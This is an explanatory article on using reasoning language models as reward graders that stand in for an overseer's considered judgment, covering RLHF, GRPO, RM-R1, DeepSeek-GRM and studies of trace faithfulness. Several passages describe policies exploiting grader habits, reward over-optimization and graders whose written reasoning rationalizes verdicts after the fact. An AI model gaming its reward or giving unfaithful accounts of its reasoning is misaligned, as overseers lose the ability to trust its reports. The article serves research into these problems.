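# Using language models to simulate an overseer's extended deliberation as a reward signal

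## What it means to simulate an overseer's slow judgment

Simulating an overseer's deliberation is a method of training language models in which one model reasons at length in writing about another model's output and then scores it. The score stands in for the verdict of the overseer, the person or group whose judgment ought to decide what counts as good behaviour by the AI. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, introduced in 2022, was an early form. In it, a model reasoned briefly in writing before comparing two answers, and its verdicts supplied the training signal. Since 2024 developers have turned to models that write out much longer reasoning, hoping to bring the score closer to the overseer's slow judgment, which is the verdict the overseer would reach after ample time, information and discussion. Whether longer reasoning does this is hard to test, because slow judgments are expensive to collect.

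Training needs a substitute for the overseer's slow judgment because it requires more judgments than people could practically make. In training, a model (the policy) produces outputs, each output receives a number (the reward signal), and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that outputs with high numbers become more likely. In one run that *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) documents, the Chinese company DeepSeek sampled 16 outputs for each of 32 questions at every training step. That makes 512 outputs to score per step, and more than 200,000 over 400 steps. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), human annotators needed a median of 1.92 minutes to say which of two outputs was better and 4.73 minutes to judge with a rubric. At the rubric pace, scoring a single step of the DeepSeek run would take one person about 40 hours. Slow judgment can take much longer. *Predicting Slow Judgments*, a project page from the research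 organization Ought, allows up to five hours of thought and research for one label. At five hours per output, one training step would take 2,560 hours, more than a working year.

### Learning from a person's comparisons

The standard remedy is to collect a sample of human judgments and fit a model to them. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) described the training loop. The policy acts, a human compares pairs of short segments of its behaviour, supervised learning fits a reward model to the comparisons, and reinforcement learning trains the policy to raise the reward model's score. These steps run concurrently, so the human keeps seeing new behaviour. Language-model developers use the same method but compare pairs of written answers.

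A grader, or judge, is any model that scores or compares outputs, for training or evaluation. A scalar reward model is a grader that outputs a score directly. A generative reward model writes text, usually reasoning, and gives its score or preference in that text. The text before the score or preference is its reasoning trace, or chain of thought.

Much recent training uses GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It samples several outputs for the same prompt, takes their average reward as a baseline, and reinforces the outputs that beat it. The advantage of output i, which sets how strongly training pushes it up or down, is

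A_i = (R_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Four essays with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 have a mean of 0.5, and their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that only an output's score relative to others from the same prompt matters. A grader that is equally generous to every answer on a prompt therefore does no harm, but one that favours long answers does, because length varies within the group.

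The underlying human labels are mostly quick judgments that people do not hold firmly. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 online annotators choose between pairs of AI answers. On four trials each, the next page showed the rejected answer under a heading that called it their choice. The annotators did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps, and some wrote confident reasons based entirely on the answer they had rejected. Some may have noticed a swap but trusted the website, since 40% of participants showed some sign of awareness. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days. They picked the same answer in 73.9% of the comparisons where they had first called one much better, and in 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but it suggests that a grader that reproduced such labels perfectly would also reproduce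 some judgments that the annotators themselves would reverse within days.

Training also puts pressure on whatever gap exists between the reward model and the person. Over-optimization is the point at which the grader's score keeps rising while the quality it stands for falls. Human labels are too costly for measuring this properly, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a large "gold" reward model play the human. They fitted smaller reward models to its labels and then optimized against the smaller ones. The gold score first rose and then fell. When they simply picked the best-scoring of n samples, the gold score followed

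gold score = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimized policy has moved from its starting point, and α and β are fitted constants. The curve peaks at d = α/2β, and selection beyond that point does damage.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a law relating the achievable gain to the number of comparisons M and the permitted divergence K. The gain grows roughly as the square root of K or log M, whichever is smaller, and the law closely fit the paper's experiments. A developer who wants to double K without over-optimizing must therefore square the number of comparisons. In these experiments too, a model played the human, so the law describes how far one can optimize against a proxy but doesn't establish which human judgment the proxy represents. Even a model that perfectly predicted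 someone's quick reactions would be a flawed model of what that person thinks a day later.

### Predicting a verdict and simulating one

The idea of aiming directly at the later verdict goes back to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who proposed "approval-directed" agents that choose the action their overseer would rate most highly after long reflection. Owain Evans, a researcher at Oxford, built on this in *Predicting Slow Judgment*, a 2017 workshop talk, where he described an agent that takes the action with the highest approval after slow judgment, such as five days of thinking. He argued that easily collected signals, such as quick ratings or ad revenue, would track that approval for a while but ultimately diverge from it. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) then tried to predict slow judgments. They collected about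 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people on two tasks, making rough numerical estimates and judging the truth of political claims. Each person gave a probability at three points, which for the political claims came after 30 seconds, after up to 90 more, and after up to a further 360. The algorithms had to predict the last answer. The results were poor. On political claims, the best algorithm had a mean squared error of 0.123, compared with 0.137 for always answering 50%. The researchers attributed this to slow answers differing less from fast ones than they had hoped, to their inability to tell differences between people from noise, and to having fewer than 2,500 questions per task, which gave the algorithms too little to learn from. They also mentioned an approach they did not try, which was to "emulate the process of human deliberate reasoning".

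Both routes have a simple formal statement. Let x be a prompt, y an output, and H(x, y, t) the overseer's verdict on y after time t, on a scale from 0 to 1. A predictor is a function f that maps the output straight to an estimate of the slow verdict. Training makes the average of

[H(x, y, slow) − f(x, y)]²

as small as possible over the cases where someone has paid for the slow verdict. A simulator works in two stages. It samples a reasoning trace v, then reads off a verdict g(x, y, v) that depends on the trace. Since one trace may go astray, it can sample K of them and average:

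score = [g(x, y, v₁) + … + g(x, y, v_K)] / K

*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) used this construction to check solutions to math problems. There, g was the probability the model assigned to "Yes" when asked whether the answer was correct, and K was normally 32. In one example, two streaming services cost $10 each, with 20% off for the pair. The correct total is $16, but the solution treated $10 as the price of both and got $8. A conventional scalar grader scored this solution 0.999, while the reasoning grader worked through the steps, found the error, and gave it an average score of 0.0015.

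As the example shows, a simulator might reach the slow verdict without having seen one, provided it goes through the right considerations, whereas a predictor needs slow verdicts to learn from. But nothing in the formula ties the trace to a particular overseer. Zhang and colleagues trained on solutions known to be right or wrong, with rationales written by another language model, which is a form of distillation (training one model on text or scores that another produced). They used no person's deliberation, and for arithmetic they didn't need any. The two designs are also less distinct than the formulas suggest, because an average over many traces is itself a function of x and y, and a developer could distil it into a predictor that answers at once.

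### Two essays and eight traces

Suppose a teacher must choose between two student essays on closing a high street to cars. Essay A is fluent and sounds authoritative, while essay B is plainer. After one minute, she would pick A with probability 0.70. Given an afternoon, she would look up A's central statistic, find that it concerns a different kind of street, and pick A with probability 0.20.

A grader acts as a predictor when prompted for an immediate score. It gives A a probability of 0.60 because its training data contained many quick labels and few slow ones. When prompted to reason first, it produces eight traces.

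| Trace | Point on which the verdict turns | Probability for A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A's statistic does not support its claim | 0.05 |
| 2 | A's statistic does not support its claim | 0.10 |
| 3 | A is too long | 0.10 |
| 4 | A is too long | 0.10 |
| 5 | A is too long | 0.15 |
| 6 | B has clearer headings | 0.15 |
| 7 | A reads more fluently | 0.85 |
| 8 | A sounds more expert | 0.90 |

The average is 0.30, so the simulator's result agrees with the teacher's considered view that A is the weaker essay. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the usual link between preferences and rewards, a preference with probability p corresponds to a reward gap of log(p/(1 − p)). A's reward is therefore 0.85 higher than the other essay's under the teacher's first impression, 1.39 lower under her considered view, and 0.85 lower under the simulator. A policy trained on first impressions would learn to write more essays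 like A.

Eight traces make a small sample. If the true share of traces favouring A were one quarter, the share observed in eight traces would have a standard error of about 15 percentage points. With 32 traces, it would be just under 8. Averaging over more traces reduces only this sampling noise. If every trace omitted the statistic because of a shared error, averaging would not correct it.

### What a long trace may be doing

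A simulator in the full sense retraces the overseer's thinking. Its text raises the considerations that would move this particular person and weighs them as she would. Traces 1 and 2 could be doing that, or the model could equally be working out a better answer by its own standards, without reference to the overseer. The difference hardly matters for a factual question, such as what the statistic measured, because anyone with enough time would find the answer. But two careful readers can disagree forever about how far good prose should excuse a bad citation, and on that question a grader that reasons better may only arrive more reliably at a view the overseer does not share.

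A model's written deliberation may justify a verdict the model has already reached. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied models deciding whether to call an external tool. The researchers could often read the decision from the models' internal activations before any reasoning appeared. Pushing the activations toward the opposite decision changed the behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark. When the behaviour changed, the models often rationalized the new choice in their written reasoning.

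Some written reasoning does contribute to the answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained small classifiers to predict a model's final answer from its activations at each point in the trace, and compared them with a second model that saw only the text. On questions that mostly call for recall, the classifiers could predict the answer long before the text revealed it. On graduate-level science questions, the answer became predictable from the activations and from the text at nearly the same time. For DeepSeek-R1, the measured mismatch was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227. The result supports theView that written reasoning helps a model compute answers to questions that are hard for it, but because these questions had correct answers and involved no overseer, it does not show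 whether the reasoning retraces an overseer's deliberation.

Evidence suggests that language-model graders partly justify their verdicts after the fact. In *Faithful or Fabricated*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) gave language-model judges pairs of summaries, one from a language model and one from older extractive software. They kept the texts fixed but labeled them with their true sources, swapped sources, or meaningless badges of quality. Both the rankings and the explanations changed with the labels. The effect shrank when judges had to write down their evidence, with quotations, before scoring and could not revise those notes. So the order of writing matters, and developers have some control over whether a grader's written reasoning guides its verdict or justifies it afterward.

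People also justify verdicts they have already reached, as Wu's annotators did, and a perfect copy of a person's reflection would include some of this after-the-fact justification. This is a reason to define the target as a verdict reached with information and discussion, and to be wary of treating what someone writes next to a quick label as their deliberation.

### Four comparisons

Studies most often compare the grader's output with a verdict. Agreement with a stronger model, with a quick human label and with a person's considered conclusion are different findings, though each may be reported simply as accuracy. Interpreting that accuracy also requires a human baseline. If people repeat their own slight preferences only 58.6% of the time, a grader that scores 60% on such pairs may be doing about as well as the labels permit.

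A more demanding test compares how far the overseer's and the grader's scores change with deliberation. The overseer's change is H(x, y, slow) − H(x, y, fast), and the grader's is its score with reasoning minus its score without. In the invented case, the teacher's score falls by 0.50 and the grader's by 0.30, which is the right direction and somewhat more than half the distance. The test is useful because people often keep their first judgment. In the pilot data that Evans presented, participants judging political claims crossed from one side of 50% to the other in only 12%, 11% and 5% of cases at the successive time limits. A grader could therefore match most later verdicts by copying first impressions, and only the cases where the overseer changed her mind can show whether it is doing so.

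A simulation can reach the overseer's verdict without the overseer's reasons. Six of the eight traces favour B, but only two of them contain what changed the teacher's mind. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap on real preference data by counting how many of a human annotator's stated reasons appeared in a model's list. In one example, two OpenAI models picked the same set of advertisements as the human expert, but o3 gave three of the expert's four reasons, while the smaller o3-mini gave none and praised the emoji instead. Of the 19 models tested, even the best recovered only about 40% of the human reasons. Training on verdicts alone lowered the match. Developers usually train a generative reward model by rewarding it whenever its stated preference agrees with the label, so it can earn reward without sound reasons, and guessing would succeed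 half the time. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found flawed critiques behind 20% to 30% of correct preferences, even in leading models. Both studies use annotators' written reasons as the standard, but annotators may have partly invented them. A match is therefore good evidence of what people would say to defend a verdict, but weaker evidence of what led them to it.

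The last kind of agreement survives training against the grader. Three of the eight traces penalize length, and two penalize the false statistic. A policy trained on these scores would learn to write shorter essays more easily than it would learn to check sources. The grader agreed with the teacher on the original pair, but that agreement would weaken as short essays with bad statistics became more common. Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs gives little warning of this. When Wu flipped a tenth of the labels in a public preference dataset and trained reward models on the result, accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points. In the smaller of two models, flipping about a sixth of the labels halved the average score gap between better and worse answers. With half the labels flipped, choosing the top-scoring answer from as many as 64 brought no improvement as measured by a clean reward model, while the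 corrupted model's own scores kept rising each time the pool grew. To find out whether a grader's agreement lasts, someone has to train a policy on its scores and then have the overseer judge the results, with time to think.

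## Reward models trained to reason before they score

Zhang and colleagues' grader checked math solutions, which were either right or wrong. Later in 2024, Mahan and colleagues applied a similar method to preferences in general. In *Generative Reward Models*, they trained a language model to write an explanation and then name the better of two answers. Later graders built on this work. Explanations in such systems ran to a few hundred tokens, or word fragments. In January 2025, DeepSeek-R1 showed that reinforcement learning on final answers could teach a model to reason at much greater length, and within months several groups were using the method to train graders. The grader writes a judgment and receives a reward if its verdict matches a label, so it becomes more likely to write judgments like the ones that matched.

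### RM-R1 and its self-written rubrics

In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) built graders of 7 to 32 billion parameters from openly available Qwen models. The grader receives a prompt and two answers, and is instructed to sort the prompt into one of two types. If the prompt calls for math, code or multi-step inference, the grader solves the problem itself and checks both answers against its solution. For all other prompts, which the researchers call chat, it writes a rubric for that question, weights each criterion and justifies the weights. It then compares the answers, quoting from each, and ends with the letter A or B.

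In one example, the prompt is "symptoms of sickle-cell disease". Answer A is a bare list of eleven symptoms, while Answer B lists seven with explanations and advice to see a healthcare provider. The grader gave accuracy 40% of the weight, comprehensiveness 30%, clarity 20% and helpfulness 10%, on the grounds that correct information matters most in medicine. It judged that two of A's symptoms, skin lesions and vision loss, were not typical of the disease, and it chose B, which matched the label. A comparison grader that had skipped the first stage of training gave relevance 40% of the weight, favored A for its longer list and chose A.

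The rubric steered the grader toward the right kind of question, but the objection is weak because sickle-cell disease can damage the retina and cause vision loss. The grader also doesn't score each criterion or calculate with the weights, so "40%" serves only as emphasis, and the final letter depends on the text as a whole.

The first of two training stages is distillation. Chen and colleagues set aside about 12% of their preference pairs and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write judgments for them. About a quarter of these judgments reached the wrong verdict, mostly on the harder chat questions. The researchers gave OpenAI's o3 each wrong judgment and the correct label, and had it write a new judgment that reached that label. They then trained the Qwen model to imitate the resulting 8,700 or so judgments.

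The second stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO on about 64,000 further pairs. For each pair, the grader writes seven judgments. Each judgment gets a reward of +1 if its final letter matches the label and −1 if it doesn't. If five of the seven match, the average reward is 0.43 and the standard deviation is 0.90, so each matching judgment gets an advantage of 0.63 and each of the others gets −1.58. Every token in a judgment shares that judgment's advantage, so a judgment that reaches the right letter through a false claim about vision loss gets as much reinforcement as one that reaches it through a true claim.

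The researchers also measured how much each part of their method contributed on RewardBench, a public test in which a grader picks the better of two answers across chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 85.8% before training and 89.5% after reinforcement learning alone. Asking for rubrics, the part of the method that looks most like a careful human grader at work, added 0.6 points, bringing the score to 90.1%. Sorting prompts by type then raised it to 90.8%, and distillation raised it to 91.4%.

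### DeepSeek-GRM and its summed scores

A month before RM-R1, researchers at DeepSeek and Tsinghua University published DeepSeek-GRM, a grader that gives each answer its own score (pointwise scoring). Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*. They built the main version on Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The grader first writes principles, which are weighted criteria for the question. It then critiques each answer and gives it a whole-number score from 1 to 10. Because it scores pointwise, it can rate a single answer, a pair or a long list.

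A pilot experiment suggested that principles help only when they are good. On RewardBench's hard chat questions, GPT-4o scored 76.1% with no principles and 75.9% with principles it had written itself. When the researchers kept only the principles that had led to correct scores, it reached 77.8%. Gemma gained more, rising from 59.1% to 64.0% with its own principles and to 68.0% with the filtered ones. Liu and colleagues' training method, self-principled critique tuning, is meant to teach the grader to produce useful principles without the filter.

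This method also starts with imitation. An older DeepSeek model judged each training item three times, and the researchers threw out judgments that disagreed with the label, along with items the model got right all three times. Because the model rarely judged some of the harder items correctly, the researchers also collected judgments after telling it which answer was best, a step they call hinted sampling.

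Reinforcement learning then trains the grader, using four judgments per item. A judgment earns +1 if the answer labeled best gets a strictly higher score than every other answer, and −1 otherwise. Only the order counts, so scores of 9 and 5 earn the same as scores of 6 and 5. The size of the gap later affects the final result, even though training on pairs never rewarded the grader for getting that size right.

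At scoring time the grader judges the same answers k times, in shuffled order, and adds up the scores:

S_i = s_i1 + s_i2 + … + s_ik

where s_ij is the score that answer i receives in judgment j. With three judgments the total runs from 3 to 30, so it can separate answers that a single score would leave tied. A second model, the meta reward model, then filters the judgments. It is a scalar model that Liu and colleagues trained to predict whether a judgment agrees with the label. The system keeps the half of the judgments that the filter rates highest and adds up only those.

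In one worked example from the paper, a user wants JavaScript code for a number sequence in which each odd-numbered term depends on its neighbours. Answer 1 mistakenly adds an extra quantity, so its third term is 11 instead of 8. Answer 2 is correct. DeepSeek-GRM judged the pair three times.

| Judgment | What the critique claims | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Filter's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both answers get odd terms wrong | 8 | 8 | −15.8 |
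| 2 | Only answer 1 gets odd terms wrong | 5 | 9 | 1.3 |
| 3 | Only answer 1 gets odd terms wrong | 7 | 10 | 1.7 |
| Sum of all three | | 20 | 27 | |
| Sum of judgments 2 and 3 | | 12 | 19 | |

The first critique is false, and the filter rates it far below the others. The error is harmless here because the critique scores both answers equally, so answer 2 wins by 7 with or without it. A false critique that scored answer 1 at 10 and answer 2 at 2 would have reversed the unfiltered result, because its 8-point gap is larger than the 7-point lead from the two sound critiques combined.

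### Longer traces, more traces and checkable labels

DeepSeek-GRM uses extra computation in parallel to make many short judgments, but a grader can also use it sequentially to make one long judgment. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a grader that does both. When its developers raised the limit on how long it could reason, accuracy on RewardBench rose at all three model sizes they tried. For parallel computation they used tournaments, because the grader compares two answers at a time. Picking the best of eight answers takes 7 comparisons in a knockout tournament. Comparing every pair takes 28, and the Elo formula from chess then turns the wins and losses into ratings. On a set of math problems, the larger grader picked a correct solution 90.0% of the time with the knockout and 90.3% with Elo ratings. Repeating each comparison eight times and taking the majority raised these figures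 only to 90.4% and 90.5%.

In *Think-RM*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches more directly. They had a reasoning model write ten traces for each preference pair, kept the longest one that reached the labeled verdict, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on those traces, and then applied GRPO. They tested it on RM-Bench, where the differences between answers are subtle and the style is often misleading. Their grader scored 75.1% with a single trace averaging about 1,800 tokens. A grader they trained on shorter machine-written explanations scored 68.6% with 16 votes and about 6,300 tokens in total.

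Before reinforcement learning with GRPO, Think-RM's traces on this test averaged about 3,200 tokens, and it scored 75.2%. The training shortened the traces by 44% and hardly changed accuracy, so much of the original deliberation had contributed nothing to the verdict.

Long reasoning traces also slow training. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that generative graders are much less efficient than scalar models of the same size, which limits their use at scale. Chen and colleagues suggest grading one batch of outputs while the policy writes the next, so that the delay is the time taken by the slower step rather than the total for both.

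The other bottleneck is labels. In *LIBRA*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) made labels from math problems with known answers. They sampled solutions from several reasoning models, compared most of the final answers with the answer key, and then hid the key. This leaves a judging problem with a reliable label, which can stand in for any competent overseer's slow judgment. Their test set has 3,740 solutions to 204 hard problems, and half of the solutions are correct. Graders that did not reason at length scored between 55.1% and 69.1%, while existing models that did scored between 73.7% and 78.7%.

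### Gains over scalar reward models

Chen and colleagues tested RM-R1 on three benchmarks, including RMB, which covers helpfulness and harmlessness in everyday situations. Their best grader averaged 81.5%, compared with 78.8% for the best scalar model, which has more than twice as many parameters.

| Benchmark | RM-R1 (32 billion) | Best scalar model (70 billion) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 90.9 | 95.1 | −4.2 |
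| RM-Bench | 83.9 | 70.9 | +13.0 |
| RMB | 69.8 | 70.5 | −0.7 |
| Average | 81.5 | 78.8 | +2.7 |

The reasoning grader's whole lead comes from RM-Bench, where it scores 26.2 points higher on math, 17.3 on code, 7.9 on chat and 0.6 on safety. Most of that advantage is on problems with a checkable answer.

These two models differ in size and training data as well as in reasoning, so comparisons on matched data are more informative. Chen and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on the same data with and without reasoning. The version that gave only a verdict averaged 77.4%, and the reasoning version averaged 81.2%. In a similar comparison in *Reward Reasoning Model*, the effect depended heavily on the kind of question. Reasoning raised accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning items from 90.9% to 98.3% and on safety from 89.5% to 90.7%, but lowered it on ordinary chat from 96.1% to 94.7% and on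 hard chat from 85.1% to 81.1%. On a separate test with human-written answers and human labels, agreement rose from 76.7% to 78.8%.

The results for DeepSeek-GRM are also mixed. A scalar model that Liu and colleagues trained from the same base on compatible data averaged 68.6% over four tests, while DeepSeek-GRM averaged 69.9% with one judgment and 72.8% with 32 judgments and the filter. But the scalar model did better on the test with checkable answers (66.7% to 59.8%) and on crowdsourced human preferences (68.3% to 64.7%). DeepSeek-GRM did better elsewhere, especially on harmlessness, where the scalar model did badly. When the researchers showed DeepSeek-GRM the correct answers, its accuracy on the checkable test rose to 91.6%. It could evidently compare an answer with a solution but had trouble finding the solution itself, and reasoning before scoring helps with a hard problem only if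 the grader can solve the problem as it reasons.

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, September 2025) tested small Qwen 3 models, which can run with or without written reasoning. It presented each RewardBench pair in both orders, so that a habit of picking the first answer could not help. For the 4-billion-parameter model, reasoning raised average accuracy by 10.5 points and took 1.8 times the computation, while seven solved examples in the prompt raised it by 4.5 points and took about eight times the computation. Reasoning raised accuracy on hard chat from 60.1% to 78.8%, the opposite of the result in *Reward Reasoning Model*. This may be because the control in *Reward Reasoning Model* had trained on hundreds of thousands of preference pairs and already scored 85.1% without reasoning, whereas the small Qwen model had received no special training as a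 judge.

Jayarao and colleagues also tried to sway the judges with irrelevant material. They added a sentence saying that 90% of people preferred one answer, attributed an answer to ChatGPT or a human expert, or mentioned that one of the assistants volunteers at an animal shelter. Averaged over all the manipulations, the verdict stayed the same about 91% of the time with reasoning and about 85% without. When another model padded the worse answer with extra words, the figures were 83% and 74%. But on hard chat, claims about who wrote an answer swayed the reasoning judge slightly more often than the non-reasoning one. On safety questions, a detailed written rubric scored 95.3%, compared with 87.7% for free reasoning. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, did worse than chance on hard chat and safety even when it reasoned.

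All of these graders rest on models from 2024 and 2025, so their absolute scores are dated, but the matched comparisons are likely to remain valid. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) surveys more than 250 papers published up to April 2025 and treats AI judges as an established source of reward. According to the survey, these judges make labels much cheaper but tend to favour their own outputs and answers in certain positions. Newer work examines the reasons behind the verdicts. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found flawed critiques behind many correct preferences, so an accuracy figure overstates how often a grader has judged well.

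### The label as the target

Each of these systems learns to match labels, so what it approximates depends on where the labels came from. In RM-R1's training data, about 66% of the pairs concern math, code or other reasoning, and a tenth come from HelpSteer2, a collection of human ratings. For some of the code pairs, a model planted bugs in working programs. In *Reward Reasoning Model*, GPT-4o labeled about 80,000 of the 420,000 pairs, so that grader partly learns to match another model's judgments. None of these papers describes collecting verdicts that people reached after ample time and discussion.

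Some labels reflect nobody's judgment. Chen and colleagues found that in a portion making up about 30% of a popular preference dataset, every rejected answer contained a formatting marker that the preferred answers lacked. A grader could have matched those labels perfectly by looking for the marker, regardless of what it wrote in its trace. Chen and colleagues removed that portion before training.

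The teacher with the two essays shows how the reward depends on the human labels. She picks the fluent essay A 70% of the time at first and 20% after checking. Suppose a grader trains on many such pairs, labeled with first impressions. A trace that cites A's fluency and picks A earns an average reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while one that identifies the false statistic and picks B earns −0.4. If the labels were her considered verdicts instead, the first trace would earn −0.6 and the second 0.6. Random labeling mistakes mostly cancel out over many pairs, but a bias that annotators share when they judge hastily does not. Training will teach the grader to produce reasoning that leads to the same biased verdicts.

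The distillation stage can make this worse. Claude's "wrong" judgments in the RM-R1 pipeline clustered on harder chat questions, where there is often no answer key and the label may be someone's preference. Some of those judgments were surely mistakes, but in others Claude may have noticed something the label had missed. In both cases, o3 writes an argument for the label. Hong and colleagues instead dropped every pair on which all ten sampled traces disagreed with the human label, although those are the pairs on which a slow second look by a person would have been most informative.

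If someone paid for considered verdicts, GRPO could train on them as easily as on quick labels. But even perfect labels would leave the reasoning trace unsupervised. The rewards are what Pan and colleagues call outcome-level, meaning that every step before the last earns zero and a single number at the end scores the whole trace. A grader could learn to match the teacher's considered verdicts by marking down essays with many round numbers, because those tend to lose, and it would earn the same reward as if it had checked the statistic.

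### Whether the trace has to be true

In 2026 experiments, Esakkiraja and colleagues and Boppana and colleagues showed that a model has sometimes settled on an answer before its written reasoning reveals one. Tapwal and colleagues showed that graders' explanations change with irrelevant source labels. The training methods described here give further reason to doubt that a grader's written reasoning shows how it reached its judgment. When o3 rewrites a failed judgment after seeing the label, it justifies a conclusion it did not reach, and the grader learns to write the same way. Hinted sampling does something similar, and Liu and colleagues noticed that the critiques it produced sometimes took shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks.

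In judgments 1 and 3 of the JavaScript case, DeepSeek-GRM states one set of criteria but scores by another. It begins with weighted principles, the first of which is correctness at 40%. It then rates each answer on instruction adherence, usefulness, level of detail and relevance, and gives an overall score close to the plain average of those four ratings. It doesn't use the stated principles or their weights in this calculation, although the principles may have shaped the critique and, through it, the ratings.

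Even so, a trace can improve a verdict without being a faithful record of what produced it. Writing lets the model do more computation before it scores. It can solve an equation, go through code line by line or recall a fact, and later tokens can draw on the earlier ones. The matched comparisons support this, since the same base model with the same data does better on hard problems when it writes first. If a developer wants only the grader's verdicts, a trace that raises accuracy from 90.9% to 98.3% is useful even if it is unfaithful.

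The reply is strongest where someone can check the verdict. On a question of taste, the developer often has only the trace to judge whether the grader weighed the right things, and if the trace is unfaithful, the developer may miss a habit that a policy will later learn to exploit. Simulating an overseer also takes more than a faithful trace, since the model's real reasons might be ones the overseer would reject. A trace might also list all of the overseer's reasons when the verdict actually came from the length of the answer.

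Think-RM includes a rough test of whether a grader benefits from reasons that people actually gave. The annotators behind its training data had written short justifications for their preferences, and Hong and colleagues trained a second grader on those. On new pairs from the same source, the two graders performed similarly. When they only had to name the better answer, Think-RM scored 81.5% and the grader trained on human reasons scored 81.0%. When they also had to say how much better it was, Think-RM scored 76.7% and the other grader scored 78.1%. On RM-Bench, which has different questions and a large share of math and code, Think-RM scored 75.1% at naming the better answer, compared with 67.8% for the other grader. The comparison is uneven because the human-style explanations averaged about 100 tokens and the machine traces about 1,800. Still, the long traces, which did not draw on the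 annotators' reasons, were most useful on problems that need working out and gave little or no advantage in predicting what those annotators preferred.

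## Training a model against a reasoning judge

Accuracy on a fixed test set doesn't show how reliable a grader will be once a policy trains against it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale (2026) therefore trained policies on rewards from two kinds of judge, one that reasons before scoring and one that doesn't. The lead author is not the Liu of the DeepSeek-GRM paper.

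The design follows Gao and colleagues, who used a large model in place of a human. Here gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, stands in for the overseer. Smaller judges learn to predict its scores, policies train on the smaller judges' scores, and gpt-oss-120b then scores the policies' outputs. The researchers chose it partly because they could read and copy its reasoning traces. They ruled out Qwen3 because they were building the smaller judges from Qwen3 models.

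### How the judges learned

The stand-in scored about 164,000 outputs from a public collection, giving each a whole number from 0 to 9. The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to produce the score immediately. The reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 8 billion, first imitated the stand-in's traces along with its scores (distillation) and then went through reinforcement learning with GRPO. In that second stage a judge's reward was

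r = 1 − (ŝ − s)² / 81

where s is the stand-in's score, ŝ is the judge's score, and 81 is the largest possible squared error on this scale. A missing or out-of-range score earned −1. Suppose the stand-in gave an essay 7. A judge that also gives it 7 earns 1, a judge that gives 5 earns 0.95, and a judge that gives 0 earns 0.40. RM-R1's all-or-nothing reward would have treated the last two alike.

The squared error also rewards hedging. If the stand-in is equally likely to give 9 or 2 and the judge can't tell which, guessing 9 gets an average reward of 0.70, while guessing 5 gets 0.85.

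The second stage, reinforcement learning, mostly fixed the judges' formatting. After imitation alone, 5% to 10% of their judgments were malformed, for example because the text never stopped. The second stage cut this to under 1%. Most of what these judges learned about the stand-in's preferences must therefore have come from imitating it.

When a judge scores a policy's output, it assigns a probability to each possible score. Liu and colleagues used the expected score as the policy's reward:

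reward = 0 × p(0) + 1 × p(1) + … + 9 × p(9)

Suppose 7 is the judge's most likely score for two essays, with probability 0.6 for each. For the first essay, the judge puts 0.3 on 8 and 0.1 on 6, which gives an expected score of 7.2. For the second, it puts 0.3 on 6 and 0.1 on 5, which gives 6.5. If the reward were the most likely score, the essays would tie, and GRPO would not favor the first.

Ties of this kind are common. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that taking the most likely score left GPT-4o with ties on 17% of RewardBench pairs and a small Llama model with ties on 35%. Taking the mean score instead was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. The mean helps less after reasoning, because a judge that has just argued for a score puts nearly all its probability on that score. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation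 of GPT-4o's scores fell from 0.103 to 0.039 when it wrote an explanation. Most of a reasoning judge's remaining uncertainty comes from which reasoning trace it samples, and the mean score after a single trace doesn't capture that.

### Similar agreement, different policies

On a fixed test of 738 outputs, the two kinds of judge agreed with the stand-in to a similar degree. Liu and colleagues measured agreement by Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Training raised the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge from 41.7 to 87.8. The reasoning judges reached 85.9 with 4 billion parameters and 89.3 with 8 billion. A developer who saw only these figures might well choose the 14-billion non-reasoning judge over the 4-billion reasoning one, since it agrees slightly more with the stand-in and writes almost nothing.

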